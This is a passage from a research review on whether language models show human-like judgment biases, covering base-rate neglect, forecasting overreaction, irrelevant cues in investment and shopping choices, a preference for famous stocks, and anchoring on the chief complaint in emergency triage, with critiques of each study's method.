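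Another experiment by Li and Rui left out the base rates. Five models read a description of Adam, who resembled a student of agricultural or veterinary science, the rarest of three fields, and estimated how likely he was to study each field. They also estimated, separately, how common the fields were, how similar Adam was to students in each, and how diagnostic the description was. By the models' own estimates, the description had a likelihood ratio close to 1, so their probabilities should have followed how common the fields were. Instead, the probabilities tracked similarity, with correlations of 0.9 or more, and the models gave rarer fields higher probabilities.

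Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet on base rates tied to gender stereotypes. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates who is the doctor, is told that one of them recently performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates what shares of doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers can apply Bayes' rule to its own numbers.

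Both models came close to the correct answer, about as close as people had, but unlike people they almost never allowed for exceptions. In 99% to 100% of trials they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the correct probability 100%. Claude's probabilities also depended on the order of the questions. When it estimated the shares first, all 210 of its probabilities were 100%, and when it estimated them last, the median was 95%. The order adds no evidence, but it changes which numbers the model has already written when it gives its probability.

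Vitali and Banaji then had the models rate a fictional Person X, who thinks a man is more likely than a woman to be a doctor when both have performed surgery. On seven-point scales for fairness, accuracy and similar qualities, the median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used gender base rates in a similar problem about pilots. That seems too harsh, because if no nurse performs surgery, as the same models had estimated in the hospital task, then both people are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong.

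### Forecasting from the latest value

Bini and colleagues' two economic tasks measure the size of an error as well as its presence. One repeats an experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues in which people forecast a series of numbers. Each number depends on the one before it:

$$x_t = \mu + \rho\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\rho$, the persistence, is the share of each value that carries over to the next. If $\rho$ is 1, the best forecast is the latest value plus the constant $\mu$. If $\rho$ is 0, the best forecast is the long-run average, whatever the latest value is. The latest value is always at the end of the line on the chart, so the experiment varies its diagnosticity but not its prominence.

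Bini and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0 and the standard deviation of the shocks to 20, and simulated 100 series for each of six values of $\rho$ from 0 to 1. They could use only the six models that accept images, a large and a smaller one each from GPT, Claude and Gemini. A model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two. It then saw the chart with one more value and forecast again, for five rounds in all. To find the persistence that the forecasts implied, the researchers regressed the forecast $F_t$ for $s$ periods ahead on the latest value:

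$$F_t\,x_{t+s} = c + \hat\rho^{\,s}\,x_t + u_t$$

A $\hat\rho$ above the true $\rho$ means that the model overweights the latest value.

For one-period-ahead forecasts, the large models' $\hat\rho$ stayed close to the true persistence. The smaller models' $\hat\rho$ was too high, most of all when the true persistence was low, so they overweighted the latest value most when it was least informative. People show the same pattern.

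The large models did worse in two variations. When they forecast five periods ahead, their implied persistence was also too high, as it is for people. Part of that gap may come from the formula, which takes a fifth root. If the true persistence is 0 and a forecast moves by only 3% of the latest value, the formula gives a persistence of about 0.5, so a small mistake looks large. In the other variation, telling the models that the series followed the equation above made their forecasts one period ahead more biased, though the same information had made no difference to people.

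Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, repeated the task in text form on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The bias still appeared, so it does not depend on reading charts. They compared each forecast revision with the error that remained afterwards. When $\rho$ was 0, the coefficient was −0.456, so after the model raised a forecast by 10, the outcome was on average about 4.6 lower than the new forecast. The coefficient moved steadily toward zero as $\rho$ increased, reaching −0.260 when $\rho$ was 1, and was statistically significant at every value of $\rho$.

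The same model also forecast monthly returns for S&P 500 companies from their previous twelve months of returns, without names or dates. Each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised its forecast by 0.39 points. Real returns over such short periods tend to reverse slightly, so the effect should have been negative. By unofficial estimates, Qwen3-32B is about the size of the smaller models in Bini and colleagues' study, and it overreacted as those models did.

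### Investing after seeing a price chart

The second task comes from Bose and colleagues, who showed people a chart of a share's price over one year and asked how much of 1,000 monetary units they would invest in it for the next twelve months, with the rest going into a safe bank account. The researchers wanted to know whether the visually striking parts of the chart influenced the investment.

Their measure of visual salience uses a machine learning algorithm to predict how much attention each part of the chart attracts. The salience score is the average of the daily returns, weighted by this predicted attention. Suppose a share rises 2% on one day and falls 1% on another. If the rise attracts 70% of the attention, the score is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1%. If the fall attracts 70%, the score is −0.1%. The overall return is the same in both cases, but the score is higher when the rise attracts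 more attention. Among people, a higher score predicted larger investments even after the researchers controlled for several other theories of choice.

Bini and colleagues showed the same six models 2017 charts of 1,000 US shares, four times each. In their regression, one coefficient measures how the smaller model of each family responds to the score, and another measures how much that response changes in the larger model. Their sum is the larger model's total response, as a fraction of the endowment per unit of the score.

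| Family | Smaller model | Change with size | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.0105 | +0.0089 | −0.0016 |
| Claude | −0.0002 | +0.0173 | +0.0171 |
| Gemini | −0.0301 | +0.0225 | −0.0076 |

Bini and colleagues conclude that the larger models' investments depended more on visual salience, as people's do. This dependence increased with model size in all three families, and the increase was statistically significant for Claude and Gemini. But only Claude 3 Opus clearly invested more in shares with salient gains. The smaller Gemini model avoided such shares, and the larger one avoided them less. Bini and colleagues regard the smaller models' avoidance as sensible, because salience-driven investors may have made these shares too expensive. On that view, the larger GPT and Gemini models moved away from a sensible strategy, which is a weaker finding than gaining a human bias.

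The same regression also gives evidence against the idea that larger models are generally more human. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between gambles, gives each share a value based on its past returns. The larger GPT model responded to that value much less than the smaller one did (0.027 against 0.084), and Gemini's response hardly changed with model size. At the regression's baseline, the larger GPT and Claude models invested 9 and 16 percentage points less of their endowment than the smaller ones, while the larger Gemini model invested 7 points more.

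Bose and colleagues treat the salience score as part of people's preferences, but an investor might also put more money into a share because a striking rise makes her expect another. The task cannot distinguish between these explanations because the models gave only an amount to invest. Asking them to forecast the price as well would show which explanation applies.

### What 64 coin tosses are worth

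*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether recent language models neglect sample size, as Griffin and Tversky's students did. It covers nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model saw earlier tosses of a coin of unknown bias, either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary of the counts. It then saw more tosses, usually sixteen, and estimated the coin's bias.

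One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the next toss should move the first estimate much more. Li and colleagues therefore measured how many new tosses the old evidence was worth:

$$\text{worth} = 16 \times \frac{\text{effect of the old proportion on the estimate}}{\text{effect of the new proportion on the estimate}}$$

An observer who follows Bayes' rule counts 64 earlier tosses as 64, so 16 new tosses get 20% of the combined weight. The nine models weighted a record of 64 tosses as if it held between 20 and 53, and at the low end the 16 new tosses got 44% of the weight. They weighted a summary of the same 64 tosses as if it covered anywhere from 9 to 151, which gave the new tosses between 64% and about 10% of the weight. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

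The models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64, a nearly pure case of sample-size neglect. Li and colleagues argue that a model keeps an answer but not the amount of evidence behind it, and has to recover that amount from the text in its context. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form.

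The credibility of a source is another kind of weight in Griffin and Tversky's sense. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested it with evidence of varying quality and found that stronger evidence could significantly raise the confidence that models stated in words. But GPT-4o's token probabilities, the chances it assigns to each possible next piece of text, did not properly reflect how credible or specific the evidence was.

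No one seems to have given language models the card test that showed people overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones. The nearest equivalent is a forecasting experiment by Kremer and colleagues, which *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats on models including GPT-4 and Qwen-72B. The experiment measures how far forecasters move towards the latest observation, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). In a stable setting, where fluctuations are temporary, the right amount is 0, and people moved 0.59. In an unstable setting, the right amount is 0.94, and people moved 0.89. The models also moved too far in the stable setting and not far enough in the unstable one, but they moved less than people in both. Overall, their decisions were closer to the best ones than people's were.

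### Evidence that models move too little

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that models from five families gave the evidence they read a weight below 1, meaning that they updated on it less than Bayes' rule requires. The test uses short statements, such as one in which a speaker prefers reading social observers and then names a favorite author. From the probabilities that a model assigns to the words, the researchers calculated the probability of each author before the remark, the probability of the remark given each author, and the probability of each author after the remark. They then compared the actual change in the log odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires, across 6,460 combinations.

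Larger models updated more consistently. The correlation between actual and required changes rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 with 15 billion parameters. But every model updated too little. In the results table, the weight on the evidence (Grether's $b$) ranges from 0.295 to 0.482, so a remark that should triple the odds would multiply them by only about 1.4 to 1.7.

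This is evidence against simple overweighting, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so the measured likelihood ratios are noisy, and noise of this kind flattens a regression line. If the noise is random, the true slope could be as high as the measured slope divided by the squared correlation. For the largest Qwen model, the true weight on the evidence could therefore lie anywhere between 0.48 and 0.87 (0.482/0.743²). The researchers suspect that the remarks' low probability has something to do with the result. They also tested only base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and the largest had about 15 billion parameters.

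Newer and larger models do not clearly update too little on new evidence. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models evidence from trials held at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. They presented the evidence in three rounds, starting with either the prosecution's or the defense's strongest evidence. When the large models were not told how to update, their beliefs correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian answer and depended only partly on the order of the evidence. Smaller models were noisier. In the biochemical experiments described earlier, by contrast, every model overreacted to new data.

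Filbry and colleagues tested open models from 2026, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, on invented proteins. Each model was given the exact probabilities of every measurement and had to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to. With reasoning mode off, the newer models often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability. Such errors lowered the final probability on the correct class by at least 30 percentage points compared with an ideal reasoner. With reasoning mode on, the models' updates were almost exact in the simple version of the task.

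### What counts as a biased answer

Sorting answers into categories loses information even when the categories are right. On the Jack question, none of Claude 3 Opus's answers were rational, 10% were human-like, and the remaining 90% were classed as "other". Those answers might have been a few points from the correct probability or far from it.

Bias tests can also count sound answers as biased. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, ran a much larger test, with 45 models, eight biases and more than 2.8 million answers. They report that models gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. In one of their examples, one of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress pants and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to say that the one in the shirt is the therapist,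 because either person is equally likely to be the therapist. That is true only if the clothes are ignored. Electricians wear overalls to work far more often than therapists do, so by Bayes' rule the "biased" answer is more likely to be right.

Scenarios like this one make the headline percentages hard to interpret. The study is more useful for comparing conditions on the same scenarios. Availability bias is the tendency to judge an event's probability by how easily an example comes to mind. Adding detail to the prompt reduced this bias by up to 14.9%, but increased the tendency to blame behavior on a person's character by up to 8.8%.

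Even a well-scored questionnaire leaves out much of what an agent does. It supplies all the evidence, so it cannot test whether a model would have looked for more, and a wrong answer has no consequences for the model. Researchers also usually ask each question in a fresh conversation, where a model's answers need not be consistent with each other. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above one threshold or another. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers usually broke the basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios, for example by adding up to more than 100%. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of thirty.

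Sobotka and colleagues found that models that updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires early in a game drifted away from it as the game went on. This is relevant to agents because they keep much of their work in one long conversation.

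## Choice experiments with irrelevant cues and familiar names

Most of the bias tests asked models only for a judgment. Testing whether a model acts on its judgment requires asking for both a probability and a choice while varying something that should affect neither. Zheng (2026) did this in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, using pictures as the irrelevant cue.

### A picture before an investment

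Zheng adapted a task that earlier researchers had given to people. A model chooses between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that pays either $10 or −$10. The stock is equally likely to be good, in which case it pays $10 three times in four, or bad, in which case it pays $10 one time in four. It stays the same type for six rounds, and the model sees its payoff after every round, whichever asset it chose. Each payoff is therefore a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 or 1/3. After $k$ gains in $n$ rounds,

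$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + 3^{\,n-2k}}$$

At a belief of $p$, the stock pays $10p - 5$ on average, so it beats the bond only when $p$ is above 0.8. One more gain than losses raises $p$ only to 0.75, while two more raise it to 0.9. There is no reason to buy the stock to learn about it, because the model is shown the payoff either way.

Before each choice, the model saw one of 691 images and described the past events or memories the image brought to mind. The images ranged from a murder scene to a successful marriage proposal, and ten volunteers had rated how positive each one was. The instructions stated that the image had nothing to do with the investment. After each round's payoff, the model gave its probability that the stock was good. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4, each played 100 games of six rounds.

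The models bought the stock in a little under 40% of rounds after the most negative images and in about 52% after the most positive ones. Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by rating and estimated that each step up raised the chance of buying by 1.68 percentage points. The paper's headline effect of 16.8 points is ten times that figure, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, so the effect should be about 15 points. Pictures of sports had nearly as much effect as pictures of financial markets. The models' stated probabilities changed by only 0.03 points per step and averaged 49%, when the correct average was 50%.

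### Between belief and choice

The models had no evidence to search for, and their beliefs were close to correct, so the error lies in the choice. Zheng also compared rounds in which the models had stated the same probability. Over a wide range of probabilities, the models bought the stock more often after a positive image than after a negative one. A gap between beliefs and choices remained when Zheng renamed the assets "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", and even when the prompt told the models to base the choice only on their stated probability.

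The images explain only part of that gap. An investor who applied the 0.8 cutoff correctly would never buy the stock in the first two rounds and would buy it in about 21% of rounds overall, but the models bought it in 46%. They still bought it far too often when Zheng removed the images and the memory task. Perhaps the models treat a 65% chance that a stock is good as a reason to buy it, even though the bond pays more on average at that probability.

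The order of the questions weakens the claim that the images did not affect beliefs. The models chose right after seeing the image but stated their probabilities only after seeing the payoff. Zheng usually compared each choice with the belief stated in the previous round, which the current image could not have affected. In a version that asked for the probability right after the image, the images had a small but statistically significant effect on it. They still affected choices much more strongly, so most of the error seems to arise when the models turn beliefs into choices.

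### What the picture brings to mind

Zheng proposes that an image leads the model to retrieve related text, whose tone then affects its next decision. One model was shown a joyful man in front of a pile of money, recalled how well Apple's shares had done, and bought the stock. Another was shown two basketball stars crying, recalled a championship the Los Angeles Lakers had lost, and chose the bond.

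The models' written memories support this account. When Zheng's regression included the tone of the memory, the rating of the image no longer had a significant effect. Even among responses to the same image, the models were more likely to buy the stock when the memory was more positive. This relation was clear only for positive images.

The models produced these memories themselves, so the experiment did not assign their tone at random. Zheng therefore varied the background text directly by fine-tuning GPT-4o mini, or training it further, on small sets of examples. The model bought the stock 59% of the time after training on invented good financial news and 34% after invented bad news. With invented restaurant reviews, it bought 51% of the time after positive reviews and 42% after negative ones. This shows that irrelevant text can change how much risk a model takes. It is weaker evidence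 about how a model turns beliefs into choices, because training on the reviews seems to have shifted the stated probabilities as well.

The main experiment also had the models write out their associations, which then stayed in the conversation. An agent that only sees a cheerful photograph on a web page may react differently.

Each step up in the image ratings raised the chance of buying the stock by 2.4 percentage points in the older GPT models, but by only about 0.3 points in the GPT-5 family. The GPT-5 models still earned less than they would have by acting on their own beliefs. The images had nearly three times as much effect when a model reported low confidence in its probability estimate.

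Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, found a similar difference between models when the irrelevant material was text. They gave more than 20 models problems in which either of two causes can produce an effect. If the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely. Many models adjusted less when the researchers added filler Latin or sentences from an unrelated problem, so here the irrelevant text changed the probabilities themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed, while those of smaller and older models changed much more.

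### How closely choices follow beliefs in other tasks

Other experiments have found gaps between belief and choice even without a distracting cue. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model moving around a simple grid, correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Sobotka and colleagues found that models in strategic games also failed to act on beliefs they stated in words.

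In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test that does not require knowing the model's goal. They described a patient to the model and asked for the probability of a condition, then asked for a diagnosis in a separate conversation. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, adding the diagnosis should not improve a prediction of the patient's true condition based on that probability. It improved the prediction somewhat in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by an average of about 15% for Llama 4 Scout but about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

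This is nearly the reverse of what Zheng found. In the investment task, the stated probabilities were good and the choices were worse, whereas in the medical tasks the choices contained useful information that the stated probabilities lacked. So a researcher who finds a gap between stated beliefs and choices cannot assume that the stated belief is the better guide.

The gap also shrinks in stronger models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a hidden-role game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's belief, could predict its answers to questions they had held back. For the most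 capable models, predictions based on that number ranked two answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time.

Some of the questions described the same decision in different ways. For example, acting when the probability is above one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet at two-to-one odds. The wording is an irrelevant cue, and it affected the most capable models much less than the others. Those models seem to apply a rule consistently when the prompt gives them one, though they may still choose poorly when they have to work out the cutoff themselves.

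### A treat or a routine purchase

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) used 140,000 product choices and 12 models to test whether models and people make the same mistake for the same reason when irrelevant details shift their choices in the same direction. The test is based on a theory by Shleifer and other economists, in which a person first compares a decision with past ones to categorize it, and the category then determines how much price and quality matter. For example, jam seems like a luxury in an organic farm shop, so quality gets more weight, but it seems like a staple in a convenience store, so price gets more weight.

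Each question offered a standard and a premium version of a product. The researchers added one of five kinds of cue that framed the purchase as either a treat or a routine need. For example, the shopper was considering an upgrade or replacing something worn out, or was paying with a gift card or from a checking account. Every model chose the premium version more often with a treat cue than with a routine one, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so. Most of the difference came from the routine cues, because the models already leaned towards the premium version without a cue.

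A shift in choices could arise in two ways. The treat cue might add a fixed bonus to the premium product, whatever its price, or it might make the model care less about price, as the theory predicts. To tell these apart, the researchers raised the premium price in ten steps, up to double, and estimated

$$\ell = \beta_H H + \beta_R \ln r + \beta_{HR}\, H \ln r + \text{controls}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's log odds of choosing the premium version, $H$ is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a routine cue, and $r$ is the factor by which the price has risen. The coefficient $\beta_R$ is the sensitivity to price under a routine cue and should be negative. The coefficient $\beta_H$ is the fixed bonus, and $\beta_{HR}$ is the change in price sensitivity caused by the treat cue. A positive $\beta_{HR}$ means that price matters less for a treat.

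The invented numbers in this table show why the price changes are necessary. In this example, $\beta_R$ is −2 and the treat cue adds 1 to the log odds at the original price. In the last row, the cue also halves the sensitivity to price.

| Chance of choosing the premium version | Original price | Doubled price |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cue | 62% | 29% |
| Treat cue, fixed bonus only | 82% | 53% |
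| Treat cue, price also matters less | 82% | 69% |

At the original price, the two explanations predict exactly the same choices. They differ only when the price changes.

Sun and colleagues ran the same regression for quality, where $r$ is the ratio of the two products' quality scores and a positive $\beta_{HR}$ means that quality matters more for a treat. The regression covers ten models because GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not provide the necessary log odds. In 26% of the combinations of model and cue, both weights changed as they do in people. In 62%, only one did, and in 12%, neither did. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, about 25% of combinations would match people on both.

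All of the models responded systematically to price and quality, becoming less likely to choose the premium version as its price rose and more likely as its quality rose. Their choices also fitted the theory's first step, in which people categorize a decision. When a question had no cue, models chose the premium version 74% of the time after eight example purchases with treat cues, compared with 49% after eight routine examples. Cues also had the most effect on products that are neither clearly treats nor clearly necessities.

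The models' choices therefore shift as people's do, but the models don't reliably show the change in weights that is supposed to cause the shift. If the theory is right about people, this is good evidence against a shared mechanism. Sun and colleagues did not give the same questions to human subjects, so the human side of the comparison comes from the theory and earlier studies.

These cues are also probably relevant to the choice. A shopper who calls a purchase "just a practical choice" has told the assistant something about what they want, so recommending the cheaper product may be good service. The gift card is closer to an irrelevant cue, because the shopper keeps any unspent balance in both versions of the prompt. It had the smallest effect, raising premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for the cue that called the purchase a small reward.

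Stronger models resisted Zheng's images but not the shopping cues. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive to the cues than the largest Qwen 3 model tested, and reasoning mode did not make the Qwen models less sensitive. Stronger models may have treated the images and cues differently because Zheng told them that the image was unrelated to the task, whereas the cues appeared as facts about the user. A model that is better at working out what a user wants should respond more to such facts.

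### Apple, Microsoft and the rest

A familiar name can also act as a cue. A company that appears often in a model's training data is likely to be easier for the model to recall, so a preference for it may be a form of availability bias. A model that has to name a few shares out of thousands faces the same kind of choice as the individual investors Barber and Odean studied, who tended to buy shares that had caught their attention.

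Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models for investment recommendations using 16,200 prompts that varied the user's budget, time horizon, risk tolerance, preferred category and market conditions. They measured how concentrated the recommendations were with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one product gets everything. The index averaged 0.95 for shares. Four prompting techniques meant to reduce the bias, including an instruction to treat products fairly, lowered the index by an average of only 0.02 across all types of investment.

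Equal amounts are a poor standard for good advice, though, because a fund that held every company in proportion to its market value would also have a high Gini index. The amounts recommended for individual companies are more revealing. Of the money Qwen-Plus recommended putting into shares, 31.6% went to Apple, which made up well under a tenth of the S&P 500 at the time. Microsoft appeared in about 83% of GPT-4o's answers about shares. Every model put Microsoft among the three companies that received the most money, and six of the seven put Apple in the top two.

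Open-ended requests cannot show whether a model would keep its preference after seeing evidence against it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested this with 427 companies from the S&P 500. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented arguments for buying and selling each share, and every argument predicted a 5% price change. Six models then saw equal numbers of arguments on each side and had to choose "buy" or "sell". Because the evidence was balanced, the researchers attributed any consistent choice to what the model had learned in training. They repeated each decision ten times in random order and calculated

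$$\text{preference} = \left|\frac{\text{buys} - \text{sells}}{10}\right|$$

The table compares the largest quarter of these companies by market value with the smallest.

| Model | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

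Lee and colleagues conclude that most models prefer large companies, and they suggest that this is because training data contains more text about them. But the formula takes an absolute value, so a model that sells a share ten times out of ten scores 1, just like one that buys it every time. The scores therefore show that the models chose more consistently for larger companies, but not whether they favored buying them. A model that chose at random between buying and selling would average about 0.25, so GPT-4.1 was closer to indifference than its score of about 0.4 suggests.

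Next, the researchers took the group of companies about which each model had the strongest preference and gave the model more arguments against that preference than for it. When all the arguments were against the preference, the models changed their decisions nearly every time. When even a few arguments supported it, they changed their decisions much less often, although most of the evidence still opposed it. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences, changed their decisions least often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed theirs more often.

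The pattern that Lee and colleagues call confirmation bias is also consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose each argument multiplies the odds by the same amount in one direction or the other. Three arguments against and two in favor then amount to one argument against. A model whose initial view is worth two arguments should keep that view here, but abandon it when there are three arguments against and none in favor. Whether the models were biased depends on whether their initial views deserved that much weight. That seems unlikely for short-term price changes, since general familiarity with a company is little help in predicting whether its next 5% move will be up or down.

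### Is fame a proxy for low risk?

Recommending well-known companies can be reasonable, because they are usually large, and the shares of large companies tend to fluctuate less and are easier to sell. An adviser who knows nothing else about two companies could sensibly use size as a guide to risk. Fame can also lead investors to useful information, as Smolinski and Saridevi found with the disclosures of famous fund managers.

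Low risk does not explain these results very well, however. It might explain why a model buys large companies' shares, but in Lee and colleagues' experiment, consistent selling raised the score just as much as consistent buying. All 427 companies had also been in the S&P 500 for five years, so even the smallest were fairly large and established. In Zhi and colleagues' study, users differed in how much risk they would accept, yet Microsoft appeared in most of GPT-4o's answers. When the same models divided money between types of investment, GPT-4o favored savings and GPT-3.5 Turbo favored shares, which suggests different attitudes to risk, but both ranked Microsoft among their top three shares. Putting nearly a third of the money into one company is not cautious either, because a more widely spread portfolio depends less on any one company.

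Fame would be a fair proxy for risk if it stopped affecting the model's choices once the model had better information about risk. An experimenter could test this by giving a model each company's volatility, debts and earnings, then swapping a famous name for an obscure one without changing the numbers. Any difference in the model's choices would be due to the name. Neither study did this. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study that came closer by measuring how a company's name changes the sentiment a model finds in a single sentence.

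## Medical triage as the evidence arrives

In most of the experiments so far, a model saw all its evidence at once, but in an emergency department the evidence arrives in stages. A patient first describes the main problem, called the chief complaint. The pulse, medical history and answers to follow-up questions come later. The chief complaint is prominent and easy to get, so a model that overweights such evidence would probably rely on it too much.

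A triage nurse decides how long each patient can safely wait. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Patients who need immediate life-saving treatment are level 1, and those who are at high risk, confused or in severe pain are level 2. The nurse sorts everyone else by how many kinds of resources they will probably need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. A dangerous vital sign can then move a level 3 patient up to level 2.

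Suppose a woman complains of stomach pain, and the nurse expects her to need blood tests and a scan, which puts her in level 3. If her pulse turns out to be 115, above the adult limit of 100, she may belong in level 2, and nothing in her complaint would have shown it.

### Six models and a growing conversation

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether language models use this later evidence. They used language models to turn 425 hospital records, spread about evenly over the five levels, into conversations of about 20 turns between a nurse and a patient. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations. Six models labeled each conversation after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and again after each quarter of the remaining turns. The models also labeled the complete written records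 behind the simulated conversations. They did not choose the nurse's questions, and the main tests ran with reasoning mode off.

The score is quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on an ordered scale that penalizes large misses most:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared gap between the model's levels and the correct levels}}{\text{mean squared gap after pairing the same levels at random}}$$

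Confusing level 1 with level 5 gives a squared gap of 16, compared with 1 for confusing level 1 with level 2. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. A model that assigned every patient to level 3 would also score 0, although it would never miss by more than two levels. When both sets of labels are spread evenly over the five levels, the average squared gap expected by chance is 4, so a rater who is right half the time and one level off the other half scores about 0.88.

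| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Whole conversation, clinician-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.481 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.629 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.544 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.614 |

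The first three columns cover the same 425 cases. Every model did worse at all five points in the conversations than on the complete records. As the conversations went on, only GPT-5.5 improved from its first label to its last, by less than 0.02, and the two Qwen models got clearly worse.

The scores on the clinician-written conversations were also flat but mostly much higher, so the synthetic dialogue may account for some of the drop. These scores are rough because there were only 50 conversations. The 95% interval for Gemma 4 31B's 0.629 is about 0.37 to 0.83.

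The models' labels were concentrated in levels 2 and 3, and all six models underrated the urgency of many level 1 patients. The simulation may encourage that error, because a patient who answers a nurse's questions for 20 turns seems unlikely to need resuscitation. The models also agreed with each other far more than with the correct labels (average pairwise kappa was above 0.7), so a vote among them would not remove their errors.

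### Deleting, moving and shuffling the complaint

To find out which turns determined the label, Srirag and colleagues edited the simulated conversations and scored the models again. The table shows how much kappa changed.

| Model | Complaint deleted, first label | Complaint deleted, last label | Complaint moved to the end, last label | First half of later turns deleted, last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
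| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.069 | −0.019 | −0.018 | −0.011 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.003 | +0.004 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.085 | −0.010 | +0.013 | +0.002 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.206 | −0.089 | −0.034 | +0.007 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −0.126 | −0.040 | −0.020 | −0.006 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −0.169 | −0.062 | −0.026 | −0.008 |

Deleting the complaint made the models' first label worse, and for three models the last label was still clearly worse. Deleting half of the later turns made almost no difference. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the complaint.

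Moving the complaint to the end hardly changed the score for the models' final labels, and shuffling all the turns changed it by no more than 0.025. The complaint therefore seems to influence the final label through its content rather than its position. The models did nearly as well without the complaint once they had read everything else, so they do use later turns when the complaint is missing. But they fail to combine the two sources to do better than they would with either alone. However, kappa measures agreement with the correct label, so a model could change many of its labels and keep the same score.

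The patient's complaint is also real evidence, so it is an awkward test of anchoring. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes an anchor as a first piece of information that sways later judgments even when it is arbitrary or irrelevant. But a complaint of crushing chest pain should sway a nurse, and the Emergency Severity Index relies on the complaint and the first vital signs to identify patients at levels 1 and 2.

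*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) comes closer to a clean test because it compares patients who all had heart failure but whose triage notes did not all mention it. The patients had come to emergency departments short of breath. When the note mentioned heart failure, physicians were slower or less likely to test for a blood clot in the lungs.

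### Warning signs found and not used

Srirag and colleagues also checked whether the models notice the later evidence. They asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs in the turns after the complaint, and counted the signs that both models found. The average was 3.8 for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients in the simulated conversations, and 5.0 and 0.8 in the clinician-written ones. The later turns help to separate urgent patients from the rest, and the models can find the signs when prompted. In some laboratory tasks, agents also find evidence and then fail to use it.

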